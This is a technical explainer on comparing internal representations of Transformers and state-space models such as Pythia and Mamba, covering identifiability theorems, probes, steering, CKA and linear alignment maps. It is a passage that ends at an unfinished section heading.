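# Comparing internal representations in Transformers and state-space models: learned alignment maps and shared readouts

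## Transformers, state-space models and the vectors inside them

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most large language models are Transformers, which relate tokens to one another through an operation called attention. State-space models (SSMs), a prominent alternative, instead carry a fixed-size memory along the text and update it at each token. Mamba is the best-known SSM for language. Gu and Dao (2023) trained it on the same text and with the same tokenizer as Pythia, a family of research Transformers from the non-profit EleutherAI. Mamba matched or beat the Pythia model of similar size on every benchmark they reported.

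Researchers want to know whether a Transformer and a state-space model that learned the same task from the same text also represent the same things internally. They built most of their tools for looking inside language models on Transformers, and they want to know which findings apply to state-space models.

Transformers and state-space models have the same basic structure. Both turn each token into a vector, r, and pass it through a stack of blocks. Each block computes an update from r, usually also using information from earlier tokens, and adds the update to r. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last block, the model converts the vector at each token position into next-token probabilities. The architectures differ in how a block gets information from earlier tokens.

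### Attention and recurrence

In a Transformer, learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update token t, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token up to t, scales the results, and passes them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the average of the values under those weights. For a whole sequence this reads

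Y = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and a mask hides later tokens. When the model generates text it keeps the keys and values of all past tokens, so as not to compute them again. This store is the attention cache, and it grows with every token.

An SSM layer works by a recurrence:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t
y_t = C_t h_t

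Here x_t is the layer's input at token t, y_t is its output, and h_t is the recurrent state. A_t sets how much of the old state is kept, B_t how the new input enters, and C_t what the layer reads out. (Many versions also add a term D_t x_t to the output, which bypasses the state.) If the state starts at zero, repeatedly substituting the first line into itself gives y_t as the sum of C_t A_t ⋯ A_(s+1) B_s x_s over all tokens s up to t. An early token therefore affects y_t only through the product of the A matrices for the tokens after it, up to t.

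Earlier SSMs used the same A, B and C at every step. In Mamba, Gu and Dao instead computed B_t, C_t and a step size Δ_t from the current input, and set A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where A is a learned diagonal matrix with negative diagonal entries. A large Δ_t erases the state and takes in the current token, while a small one keeps the state and ignores the token. Mamba runs a separate small recurrence of this kind for each input channel, and all channels in a layer share B_t and C_t.

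Attention and state-space layers perform closely related operations on a sequence. In *RNN as Linear Transformer*, a study of vision models, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025) write both as Y = MX, where the matrix M holds the weight that each token gives to each earlier one. In *Transformers are SSMs*, Dao and Gu (2024) show that when A_t is a single number times the identity matrix, the recurrence equals a form of attention without the softmax, with C_t as the query, B_t as the key and x_t as the value. They built Mamba-2 on that restriction. These results describe what the layers can compute, but they leave open which vectors a particular trained model uses to compute it.

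### Three places where information sits

Transformers and Mamba both have a residual stream, but only Transformers have an attention cache and only Mamba has a recurrent state.

A Transformer's key-value cache keeps a separate, uncompressed entry for each past token, whereas a state-space model's recurrent state compresses the whole past into a fixed set of numbers, none of which corresponds to, say, the key of token 7. Mamba-130M, the smallest released Mamba, doubles its 768-dimensional residual stream to 1,536 channels inside each block. With the usual 16 state numbers per channel, its recurrent state holds 24,576 numbers per layer, however long the text is. Pythia-160M, its nearest Transformer counterpart, stores a key and a value of 768 numbers each per token and layer. After 16 tokens, the cache in one layer is as large as Mamba's state in one layer, and after 2,048 tokens (the context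 length in training for both models) it is 128 times as large.

The residual stream and the recurrent state also hold different information within one model. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, describe the stream as local to a token and the state as a compression of everything before it. They tested this on prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept, such as the city in a question about which U.S. state the Space Needle is in. For each place in the network, they used the model's averaged derivatives to build a linear map into vocabulary scores, then checked how highly the unstated concept ranked. On Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion parameters, the state gave better recovery than the stream on all six families of tasks. One of the widest gaps was on order-of-operations problems, where the stream scored 0.460 and the state 0.795 on a scale from 0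 to 1. The result was weaker for one variant of Mamba-3, where the state did better on only four of the six families, even with the best of several state readings chosen for each family. Wang and Reid note that in a hybrid model with Mamba-2 and attention layers, reading the stream and the state together still misses the information in the attention cache.

For these reasons, comparisons across architectures usually start from the residual stream. Jiang (2026) points out in *Refit the Probe* that Mamba's code returns the stream in two pieces, which the researcher has to add together. The layers also do not correspond one to one. Mamba-130M has 24 blocks and Pythia-160M has 12, because Gu and Dao use two Mamba blocks to match the parameters of one Transformer layer, which consists of attention followed by a small feed-forward network.

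### Why a direction in one model means nothing in another

All the vectors that can occur at one place in a network, such as the residual stream after the sixth block, belong to one activation space. A direction is a unit vector in that space. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a few directions, and the activation space is its ambient space. Researchers often find that a direction or a small subspace encodes a recognisable property, such as whether a statement is true.

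Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M both have residual streams of 768 dimensions, so it is possible to take the dot product of a direction from one and a direction from the other. The result is meaningless, because nothing in training ties axis 1 of one model to axis 1 of the other. Suppose that both models represent whether the subject of a sentence is plural, one along its first axis and the other along its second. The dot product of these two directions is zero, although they represent the same thing. The first axes of the two models have a dot product of one, although the second model may use its first axis for verb tense. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04 in absolute value, so a researcher who compared the models this way would most likely get a number near zero whether or not they agreed.

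Each model's training fixes the coordinate system its vectors lie in, so the vectors of two models cannot be compared directly, even when the models are copies of one network trained from different random starting points. Matching the dimensions does not solve this problem. Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *NinaXander*, chose a Transformer and a recurrent model (RWKV, not Mamba) with the same tokenizer, depth and width (4,096) to make them easy to connect, but they still had to train a converter.

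This mistake is impossible with Pythia-410M, because its residual stream has 1,024 dimensions and the dot product of a 768-dimensional vector and a 1,024-dimensional vector is undefined.

### Changing basis in the recurrent state

For the recurrent state one can see exactly how arbitrary the coordinates are. Take any invertible matrix Q and define a new state ĥ_t = Q⁻¹h_t. Then replace the layer's matrices:

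Â_t = Q⁻¹A_tQ,  B̂_t = Q⁻¹B_t,  Ĉ_t = C_tQ.

The new recurrence gives Â_t ĥ_(t-1) + B̂_t x_t = Q⁻¹(A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t) = Q⁻¹h_t = ĥ_t, and the output is Ĉ_t ĥ_t = C_tQQ⁻¹h_t = y_t. The outputs are therefore the same for every input, though every number in the state may have changed. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, used this fact for SSMs with constant matrices. Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, proved it for matrices that depend on the input, as Mamba's do, provided Q stays fixed.

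Changing the basis so that the state h_t becomes Q⁻¹h_t also changes the vectors used to read from it or add to it. If the dot product w·h_t reads some property from the old state, Qᵀw reads it from the new one. Adding Q⁻¹v to the new state has the same effect as adding v to the old one. The product w·v stays the same, since (Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹v) = w·v, but the angle between two added vectors generally changes. Two directions in the state can therefore be nearly orthogonal in one basis and not in another, even though the layer does the same thing in both.

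Mamba's diagonal A removes much of this freedom, because the new matrix must also be diagonal. If the diagonal entries all differ, as they do when training starts, Q can only reorder and rescale the coordinates. The reordering and rescaling must also be the same in every channel, because all channels share B_t and C_t. *Context-Selective State Space Models* (Zattra, Baggio and colleagues, 2025) uses rescaling in a variant of Mamba's SSM to set every entry of B to 1 and absorb the difference into C, which saves parameters without changing the output. Mamba-2's recurrence allows any invertible Q, because A_t is a number a times the identity and Q⁻¹(aI)Q = aI.

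The residual stream has a similar freedom, with different limits, because many more components read from it and write to it.

### Probes, ablation and steering directions

Three tools produce most of the directions that researchers want to compare.

A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained on frozen activations to predict a chosen property. A linear probe computes w·r + b from an activation vector r, and its weight vector w gives a direction in activation space. High accuracy shows that the property is readable at that place in the network, but not that the model uses it.

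Ablation removes part of a model's activations while it runs, to see how this affects the model. For a single unit direction w, the usual formula is r′ = r − (r·w)w, which sets the component of the activation r along w to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The activations may well still encode the property associated with w. Jiang trained new probes on activations after this kind of ablation and found that they generally recovered the original accuracy, because other directions carried the same information. Subspace erasure is stronger because it removes directions until a newly trained linear probe can no longer predict the property.

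A steering direction is a vector added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) took the mean activation over answers that show a behaviour and subtracted the mean over answers that do not. They then multiplied the result by a number, usually between −3 and 3, and added it to the activations. This worked in Mamba's residual stream and in its recurrent state, though steering both at once had less effect than the two separate effects added together. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead steered Mamba-130M by multiplying selected activations by 2 or 5.

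### Ways to compare two models anyway

One remedy is to fit an alignment map. The researcher runs both models on the same text, collects pairs of activations at the same tokens, and fits a function (often just a matrix and an offset) that turns one model's vectors into the other's. The map can go from 768 dimensions to 1,024, and it can also convert a direction in one model into a direction in the other. Mamba and Pythia suit this method well because they share a tokenizer, which gives them the same token positions. However, the result depends on the map as well as on the models, and the map may reflect the fitting procedure or a narrow choice of text.

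Alternatively, one can compare the effects of each model's vectors in a shared readout, meaning a common set of outputs such as task accuracy or next-token probabilities, without mapping the vectors between models. Paulo and colleagues did this when they steered Mamba and a Transformer of similar size, BTLM-3B, each with its own vectors, and compared how far the probability of a behaviour moved. The largest shift was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. These figures share the same units, whereas vectors from the two models do not. However, the steering strengths were not matched, because activations in the two models differ in size and adding "one times the vector" is a larger intervention in one than in the other. Equal effects also would not have shown that the models produce the behaviour through the same internal mechanism.

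The last option is a score that needs no map. The most common is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. Let X be a table of one model's activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each dimension, and let Y be the same for the other model. Subtract from each column its mean. Linear CKA is then

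CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the sum, over all pairs of inputs, of their dot product in the first model times their dot product in the second. So CKA compares two n-by-n tables of how alike the inputs look to each model, and the number of dimensions drops out. It runs from 0 to 1.

Rotating or reflecting either model's space does not change CKA, nor does multiplying all of its activations by one constant. Other invertible linear maps do change it. For example, if a table has two uncorrelated columns of equal size, multiplying the first by 10 lowers the table's CKA with the original from 1 to 0.71, although an unrestricted linear probe could read the same properties from either version. Kornblith and colleagues intended this sensitivity. They prove that a score that no invertible linear map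 can change cannot distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, provided the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. Such a score would be useless with 500 sentences and 768 dimensions. They also argue that the relative size of directions is informative, since it tends to agree between networks trained from different starting points.

That argument is reasonable for ordinary activations but much weaker for the recurrent state. CKA is sensitive to the rescalings that a diagonal A permits, so the states of two Mamba layers can have a CKA score below 1 even when the layers' outputs are identical.

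## What equal outputs reveal about internal coordinates

A layer's recurrent state can change basis without affecting the layer's output. The final vector, from which a language model computes its next-token probabilities, can also change basis without affecting those probabilities. Under mild conditions, no other change is possible, so if two models give every next token the same probability after every text, a single linear map turns one model's final vectors into the other's. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for a broad family of models. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved a version for raw scores that is easier to follow.

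After the last block, Mamba and Pythia normalise the residual-stream vector to get the final state r(x), where x is the text so far. They then multiply r(x) by a readout matrix with one row u_i for each token i in the vocabulary. The dot product of u_i and r(x) is the logit of token i, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Why one linear map must connect the final states

Take two models with final states r₁(x) and r₂(x) of the same width d, and readout matrices U₁ and U₂. Lee and Kondor assume that:

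- the states r₁(x) span the whole d-dimensional space;
- both readout matrices have rank d, so every direction of the state affects some logit;
- the logits are equal, U₁r₁(x) = U₂r₂(x), for every text x.

Then there is exactly one matrix G with r₂(x) = G r₁(x) for every x. It is invertible, and U₂ = U₁G⁻¹.

To prove this, we take d tokens whose rows in U₁ are linearly independent. Let S₁ be the square matrix of these rows, and let S₂ be the matrix of the same tokens' rows in U₂. The rows of S₂ must also be independent. Otherwise, some weighted sum of them, with weights not all zero, would be zero, and so would the same weighted sum of the tokens' logits for every text. The same weighted sum of the rows of S₁ would then be orthogonal to every state r₁(x). Since those states span the space, that sum would be zero, which contradicts the independence of the rows of S₁.

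Both square matrices are therefore invertible. Equal logits give S₂r₂(x) = S₁r₁(x), and so

r₂(x) = S₂⁻¹S₁ r₁(x) = G r₁(x).

The matrix G is unique because two linear maps that agree on a spanning set are equal. Substituting r₂(x) = G r₁(x) into the logit equation gives U₂G = U₁, again because the states span the space.

The proof doesn't depend on the architecture because r(x) can be any function of the text, so the theorem covers a Transformer and an SSM as well as two Transformers. The map G depends only on the readout weights, so if two models had identical logits, a researcher could calculate it without running either model.

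Probabilities contain slightly less information than logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Roeder and colleagues get around this by taking ratios. The denominator of the softmax cancels, which leaves

log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)] = (u_a − u_b) · r(x).

The proof then uses differences between rows instead of the rows themselves. It requires d independent differences, so there must be at least d + 1 tokens. Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M have 768 dimensions and vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, so both have enough tokens.

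Some readouts also add a bias to each logit. Lee and Kondor handle this by appending a constant 1 to every state and each logit's bias to its readout row, then applying the theorem in d + 1 dimensions. The extra coordinate must be 1 in both models, so the map has the affine form r₂(x) = G r₁(x) + b. The second model's biases compensate for the shift b.

### Angles can change while every logit stays the same

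Suppose that a model with two-dimensional final states has the states (1, 1) and (1, −1) for two texts. Multiply the first coordinate of every state by 2 and the second by 1/2, which is the map diag(2, 1/2). Then do the opposite to the readout. For a token with the readout row (3, 1), the result is:

| | Original model | Rescaled model |
|---|---|---|
| State for text 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 0.5) |
| State for text 2 | (1, −1) | (2, −0.5) |
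| Readout row | (3, 1) | (1.5, 2) |
| Logit for text 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Logit for text 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cosine between the two states | 0 | 0.88 |

The two states were orthogonal, and their cosine is now (4 − 0.25) / (4 + 0.25) = 0.88, but no logit has changed for any token. Pythia allows this change because it multiplies each coordinate by a learned number just before the readout. Other choices of G can make any d linearly independent states orthogonal to one another.

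Outputs therefore do not determine the lengths of final states or the angles between them. If two sentences have orthogonal final states in Mamba and nearly parallel ones in Pythia, the models may still make the same predictions after them. An unrestricted linear alignment map could convert the original model's states into the rescaled model's, but a Procrustes map could not, because it can only rotate and reflect, which preserves angles.

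Readout scores stay the same after a change of coordinates, and so do the scores of linear probes when their weights are converted as for the recurrent state, from w to G⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of G times w). This conversion does not work for probes that depend on particular coordinates. Lee and Kondor tested this on synthetic 64-dimensional data with 20 random affine changes of coordinates. A full quadratic probe, converted by formula, reproduced its old scores to within about 10⁻¹¹. A quadratic probe restricted to 50 terms chosen in the old coordinates had an R² of −18.3, whereas always guessing the mean would score about 0.

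### Models of unequal width

The theorem requires the two models to have equal widths, which Mamba-130M and Pythia-410M do not. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement, and no longer requires states and readouts to use every dimension. It still requires both models to have the same vocabulary, as Mamba and Pythia do.

Marconato and colleagues base their result on a quantity they call effective complexity. It is the rank of a table with a row for every possible text and a column for every token, where each entry is the log-ratio of that token's probability to the probability of one fixed reference token. Effective complexity depends only on the outputs and cannot exceed the width of the model. They prove that two models have the same outputs exactly when an invertible linear map connects the parts of their states that affect the probabilities, with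 a matching map for the readouts. The rest of each state can be anything. For example, a model with three-dimensional states and a readout that ignores the third coordinate can have the same outputs as a two-dimensional model, and the third coordinate can be any function of the text.

It follows that if Pythia-410M makes use of all its 1,024 dimensions, no model with 768 can reproduce its outputs exactly.

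Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all models with the same outputs share. One property they consider is the linear representation of a question appended to a text, such as "Is the text written in English?". A model represents the question linearly if its state after the text and the question is an affine function of its state after the text alone, at least in the directions that affect the answer. A linear probe on the earlier state can then give the model's own probabilities of "yes" and "no". Marconato and colleagues prove that if this property lies in the part of the state that affects the outputs, either all models with the same outputs have it or none do.

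A second property is parallelism. In many language models, the difference between the readout vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is roughly parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the vectors that affects the outputs, the two differences are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is the same multiple of the log-ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. Models with equal outputs must therefore share this parallelism within that part, but they may differ in the remaining dimensions.

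The theorem does not guarantee parallelism in the complete vectors, but researchers regularly find it there. Marconato and colleagues suggest that real models may happen to use all their dimensions, or that the training algorithm or the architecture may favour solutions with this parallelism. If the architecture is responsible, parallelism found in Transformers need not appear in an SSM.

### Outputs that are close but not equal

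No Transformer and SSM trained separately will have exactly equal outputs, so approximate versions of the theorem matter more in practice. Lee and Kondor prove one for logits. If the squared difference between the two models' logit vectors averages at most ε², some linear map brings r₁(x) to within an average squared distance of ε²/σ² of r₂(x). Here σ is the smallest singular value of U₂, which is the smallest factor by which U₂ scales any vector. With σ = 0.1, the root-mean-square error in the states can be ten times that in the logits, because the states can differ a lot in a direction that barely affects the logits.

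Similar output probabilities guarantee even less about how two models' internal states are related. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and ordinary language-model training reduces it between the data and the model. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating their final states.

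The construction starts with a classifier whose readout vectors all have length ρ and point in different directions. Each input's state is closest in angle to the readout vector of its own label. Shuffling the labels among the readout vectors, and moving each input's state along with its label, gives the second model. Labels that were neighbours in the first model may then be far apart in the second. As ρ grows, both models assign almost all the probability to the same label for each input, so the KL divergence between their outputs goes to zero, but the states do not change.

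In simulations, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 at ρ = 3 to 0.0001 at ρ = 18. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if a linear map connects the two sets of states and 0 if they are uncorrelated, never rose above 0.001.

This can happen because KL divergence weights each label by its probability. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9999, moving most of the remaining probability from "dog" to "spaceship" barely changes the KL divergence but greatly changes the log-ratios that determine the states. Language models have the same problem, since most texts have only a few plausible next tokens and tens of thousands of implausible ones.

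Nielsen and colleagues also found a milder case in image classifiers they trained with two-dimensional final states on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Two of the classifiers had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other placed them between automobiles and horses. Their output distributions also differed, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the case shows that equal performance does not imply similar states, but it is not an example of the theorem. Two dimensions also force ten classes into something like a ring, while a model with 768 dimensions has far more room to put every class near all its natural neighbours.

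Some measures of closeness do guarantee similar states. Nielsen and colleagues define one that compares log-probabilities without discounting unlikely labels. If two models are within ε of each other on this measure, the dissimilarity between their representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. Dissimilarity is measured after a suitable linear change of coordinates, and 0 means a perfect match. A bound of 1 or more is uninformative, so with 768 dimensions ε would have to be below about 0.00065. The two CIFAR-10 models were about 1.55 apart. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a related bound based on the distance between logits, and shows that a small KL divergence also guarantees similarity if no probability falls below a fixed floor. A language model gives many tokens extremely small probabilities, so the floor would have to be very low.

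The benchmark results in which Mamba matched or beat Pythia are much weaker evidence than any of these theorems requires, because two models can answer the same share of questions correctly and still assign different probabilities to nearly every token.

### Middle layers have more freedom

The theorems cover only the final state, because it is the only state that a single matrix maps to the logits. Even just before the last normalisation, doubling the length of the residual-stream vector for one token but not another has practically no effect on the output, and no single linear map can undo that change.

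In an ordinary layered network, a middle layer has at least the linear freedom of the last one, because the next layer's weights can undo any invertible linear map, as *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) points out. But there is more. Consider three small networks that take two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and output x₁:

- Network A has the hidden state (x₁, 0) and reads out the first coordinate.
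- Network B has the hidden state (x₁, x₂) and also reads out the first coordinate.
- Network C has the hidden state (x₁ + x₂, x₂) and subtracts the second coordinate from the first.

All three compute the same function. One linear map turns B's states into C's, and another turns B's into A's, but no map, linear or nonlinear, can recover B's states from A's, because A discards x₂. The final-state theorem excludes such cases by requiring a full-rank readout, which a single output cannot provide for a two-dimensional state.

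*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studies two-layer linear networks, which compute W₂W₁x, and derives a formula for every pair of weight matrices that minimises the squared error on a given training set. The hidden states W₁x can contain any amount of information that is irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ ignores it or cancels it out, as in network C. For a task in which the network had to place items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues picked a solution whose hidden states formed the outline of an elephant, and the network still gave the best possible answers.

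They also fitted linear regressions from one network's hidden states to another's, which is how researchers usually fit an alignment map. The quality of the fit depended mainly on the kind of solution, and less on whether the two networks computed the same function. Hidden states with a lot of irrelevant information predicted those with less of it well, even when the networks computed different functions. The fit was poor in the opposite direction, even when the networks computed the same function. So the quality of a linear fit between the middle layers of two models is not evidence for or against their computing the same function.

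Real language models are nonlinear and have more than two layers. Braun and colleagues got similar results with a nonlinear network, though it had only two layers and was trained to recognise handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. That change preserved only the predicted classes, but they also found changes that preserve the outputs exactly and still remove the task's structure from the similarities between hidden states.

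In the linear networks, the hidden states are unique up to rotation and reflection if they and the readout weights are together as small as possible. These minimal solutions are also the least affected by random noise in the weights. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs is not enough to guarantee one of these solutions. Much work on gradient descent suggests that training favours small weights. If so, trained networks may be more alike than their outputs require. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) proves that representations in the inner layers of nonlinear networks are also nearly unique up to rigid transformations, provided the network stretches or shrinks small distances only by a limited amount. This condition is hard to check in a real network.

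The one direct test on language models is consistent with this, although it involved only Transformers. Roeder and colleagues ran four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on about 2,000 sentences and measured how well linear maps could align their states. The last layers aligned much better than the three earlier layers they tested.

### How far this supports convergence between architectures

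According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, neural networks of any architecture approach a shared representation of reality as they grow. The identifiability theorems support a narrow version of this. If a Transformer and an SSM both learned the true distribution of the same text exactly, their outputs would be equal, and a linear map would relate the parts of their final states that affect those outputs.

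Roeder and colleagues relate one model to another. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process*, prove that a perfectly trained classifier recovers the hidden factors that produced its data, up to a linear map. Any two such classifiers would therefore also match each other up to a linear map. However, the proof assumes that the factors of each class form a cluster of a particular shape on a sphere. The experiments used simulated data and images, and it is doubtful that text has this structure.

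Neither result shows that the two architectures work alike internally. Any two models with sufficiently similar log-probabilities should have final states that match linearly, so finding such a match between Mamba and Pythia adds little to the observation that their outputs are similar. A match in the middle layers would be more informative, because equal outputs do not guarantee one. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) finds that the representations of SSMs and Transformers converge locally but differ in their global arrangement.

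Similarity in the middle layers may also come from shared architectural features rather than learning. In a study of Transformers with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity to features that all Transformers share, such as the residual stream and normalisation. The lower score after training does not prove that training makes models diverge, since CKA also falls under linear changes that a network can compensate for. But a high score between Mamba and Pythia needs to be compared with the score between untrained copies of both, because they also share a residual stream and normalisation.

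## Fitting a linear map between two activation spaces

The readout weights give a formula for the map between two models' final states only when the models have identical logits, and no such formula exists for the middle layers. Researchers therefore estimate the map from examples, and the result depends on the text, the layers and the fitting rule as well as on the models.

### Collecting pairs of vectors

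The researcher runs both models on the same text, saves their activations and pairs the vectors from the same position. Because Mamba and Pythia share a tokenizer, both have processed the same text up to each position.

Different tokenizers split text in different places, so *Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) pairs each token of one model with the first token of the other that ends at the same character or later. If one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and the other into "unhapp" and "iness", the rule pairs "un" with "unhapp". The second model has then processed four letters that the first has not, and no map can correct for that difference.

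Saving one vector per text, at the last token, avoids this problem because both models have processed the whole text by then, but it yields far fewer examples. Gorbett and Jana got about 1.55 million pairs of vectors from 4,000 exam questions, which would have given only 4,000 pairs if they had saved just the last token's vector.

The researcher also chooses a layer in each model, often by relative depth. The halfway point is block 12 in Mamba-130M and block 6 in Pythia-160M. The researcher can instead try many layers and keep those that predict best, as *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) does for the attention caches of Transformers. The final test must then use text that wasn't used to choose the layers, since the best of many layers will look good partly by luck.

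Next, the researcher centres the activations by subtracting each model's mean vector, computed on the training text. A purely linear map sends the zero vector to zero, so without centring it could not account for a difference between the two means. Finally, the researcher fits the map on the training text and tests it on other documents. Held-out tokens from the training documents would make the test too easy, because neighbouring tokens often have similar vectors.

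### Least squares, ridge and Procrustes

Let X be the table of centred activations from the source model, with n rows (one per example) and p columns (one per dimension). Let Y be the same for the receiving model, with q columns. The map consists of a p-by-q matrix W and the two means, and it converts a source vector x into

ŷ = (x − μ_X)W + μ_Y.

Vectors are rows here, so W multiplies from the right.

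**Least squares** picks the W that minimises ‖Y − XW‖², the sum of squared errors over all examples and dimensions. If XᵀX is invertible, the solution is

W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY.

A linear map can stretch and shear the source space and discard some of its directions. Fitting it assumes that the receiving model's vector is roughly a linear function of the source model's vector, and requires more examples than the source space has dimensions.

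**Ridge regression** adds a penalty on large weights and minimises ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖², which gives

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.

Let s be the sum of the squared training activations along one of the source's principal directions (an eigenvector of XᵀX). The ridge penalty multiplies the least-squares coefficients for that direction by s/(s + λ). With λ = 1, this factor is 0.99 when s = 99 and about 0.01 when s = 0.01. Ridge therefore shrinks the map most along directions in which the source varies least. This is appropriate if those directions are mostly noise, but a model may encode a rare but important property in one of them.

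The same λ can have almost no effect on the fit in one model and dominate it in another, because the variance of activations differs widely between models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) reports an average variance per dimension, among texts of the same class, of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Researchers usually choose λ by checking how well each candidate value predicts examples left out of the fit.

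**Orthogonal Procrustes** allows only rotations and reflections. It minimises ‖Y − XR‖² subject to RᵀR = I. With equal widths, R leaves the lengths in X unchanged, so

‖Y − XR‖² = ‖Y‖² + ‖X‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R. The singular value decomposition writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace is largest when

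R = UVᵀ,

a solution that *Rotate2Think* (2026) credits to Schönemann (1966). Procrustes assumes that the two models arrange their inputs with the same distances and angles and differ only in orientation. This can be nearly true of copies of one network. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), Csiszárik and colleagues found in 2021 that a rotation aligned the later layers of convolutional image networks, trained from different random starting points, as accurately as a general linear map.

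Least squares and ridge work unchanged when the widths differ, but Procrustes needs an adjustment. One option is to use a rectangular matrix UVᵀ from the same decomposition. From 768 to 1,024 dimensions, this matrix preserves all lengths and angles but reaches only a 768-dimensional subspace of the receiving space. From 1,024 to 768, it discards 256 source dimensions, so it doesn't preserve every length, and it no longer exactly minimises the squared error. The other option is to first reduce both models' activations to the same number of dimensions by keeping the directions with the most variance. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) does this to align four Transformers and a Mamba model at once.

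The ridge and Procrustes solutions are related. When the ridge penalty λ is very large, the ridge solution is approximately XᵀY/λ, while Procrustes replaces the singular values of XᵀY with ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses both methods to convert steering vectors. In one setting where cross-validation selected a large penalty, the Procrustes rotation kept 85% of the ridge map's effect.

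### What R² measures and what it misses

The usual score for a map is R², computed on the test examples:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σᵢ‖yᵢ − ȳ‖²,

where yᵢ is the receiving model's actual vector for example i, ŷᵢ is the converted one, and ȳ is the mean of the actual test vectors. A perfect map scores 1. Guessing the mean every time scores 0, and a map with larger errors than that has a negative score.

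R² adds up errors over all directions, so the directions with the most variance dominate it. Suppose one direction carries 99% of the variance in the receiving model's activations and the other 767 share the remaining 1%. A map that reproduces the first direction perfectly and sets all the others to their means scores 0.99. If the receiving model encodes the truth of a statement in one of the other directions, a truth probe would be useless on the converted vectors.

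Real activations can be nearly this lopsided. Gabriel and colleagues averaged activations over the tokens of each text and found that two directions accounted for 98 to 99.8% of the variance in the middle layers of their four Transformers. In the middle of Mamba, the top two directions accounted for only 10 to 20%. An R² of 0.9 for a map into one of these Transformers may therefore reflect a good fit in just two directions, whereas the same score for a map into Mamba would require a good fit in many.

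R² can also make a map look worse than it is. Least squares shrinks its predictions when the inputs predict the targets poorly, but a Procrustes rotation cannot. If both sets of test vectors are centred and have the same total variance, a rotation has R² = 2ρ − 1, where ρ is the sum of the dot products yᵢ·ŷᵢ divided by the sum of the squared lengths of the yᵢ. With ρ = 0.4, R² is −0.2. Multiplying every prediction by 0.4 raises it to 0.16 without changing the angle between any prediction and its target.

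In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps between Transformers on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Ridge had a mean R² of 0.343 on TruthfulQA and 0.256 on GSM8K, while Procrustes scored −0.557 and −1.290. They conclude that the models are "affinely compatible but not rotationally compatible". However, their rotation had no scale factor, and they attribute part of the gap to the missing offset, so the scores are weak evidence about how well the angles agree.

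Which map is better can depend on whether the goal is accurate coordinates or matching sentences. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares Procrustes and ridge maps between language models that were each trained on a different language. Ridge had the lower squared error for all 36 language pairs. But Procrustes was better for all 36 at finding each converted vector's matching sentence among the receiving model's vectors, by an average of 0.112 on a scale from 0 to 1.

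### When the examples do not determine the map

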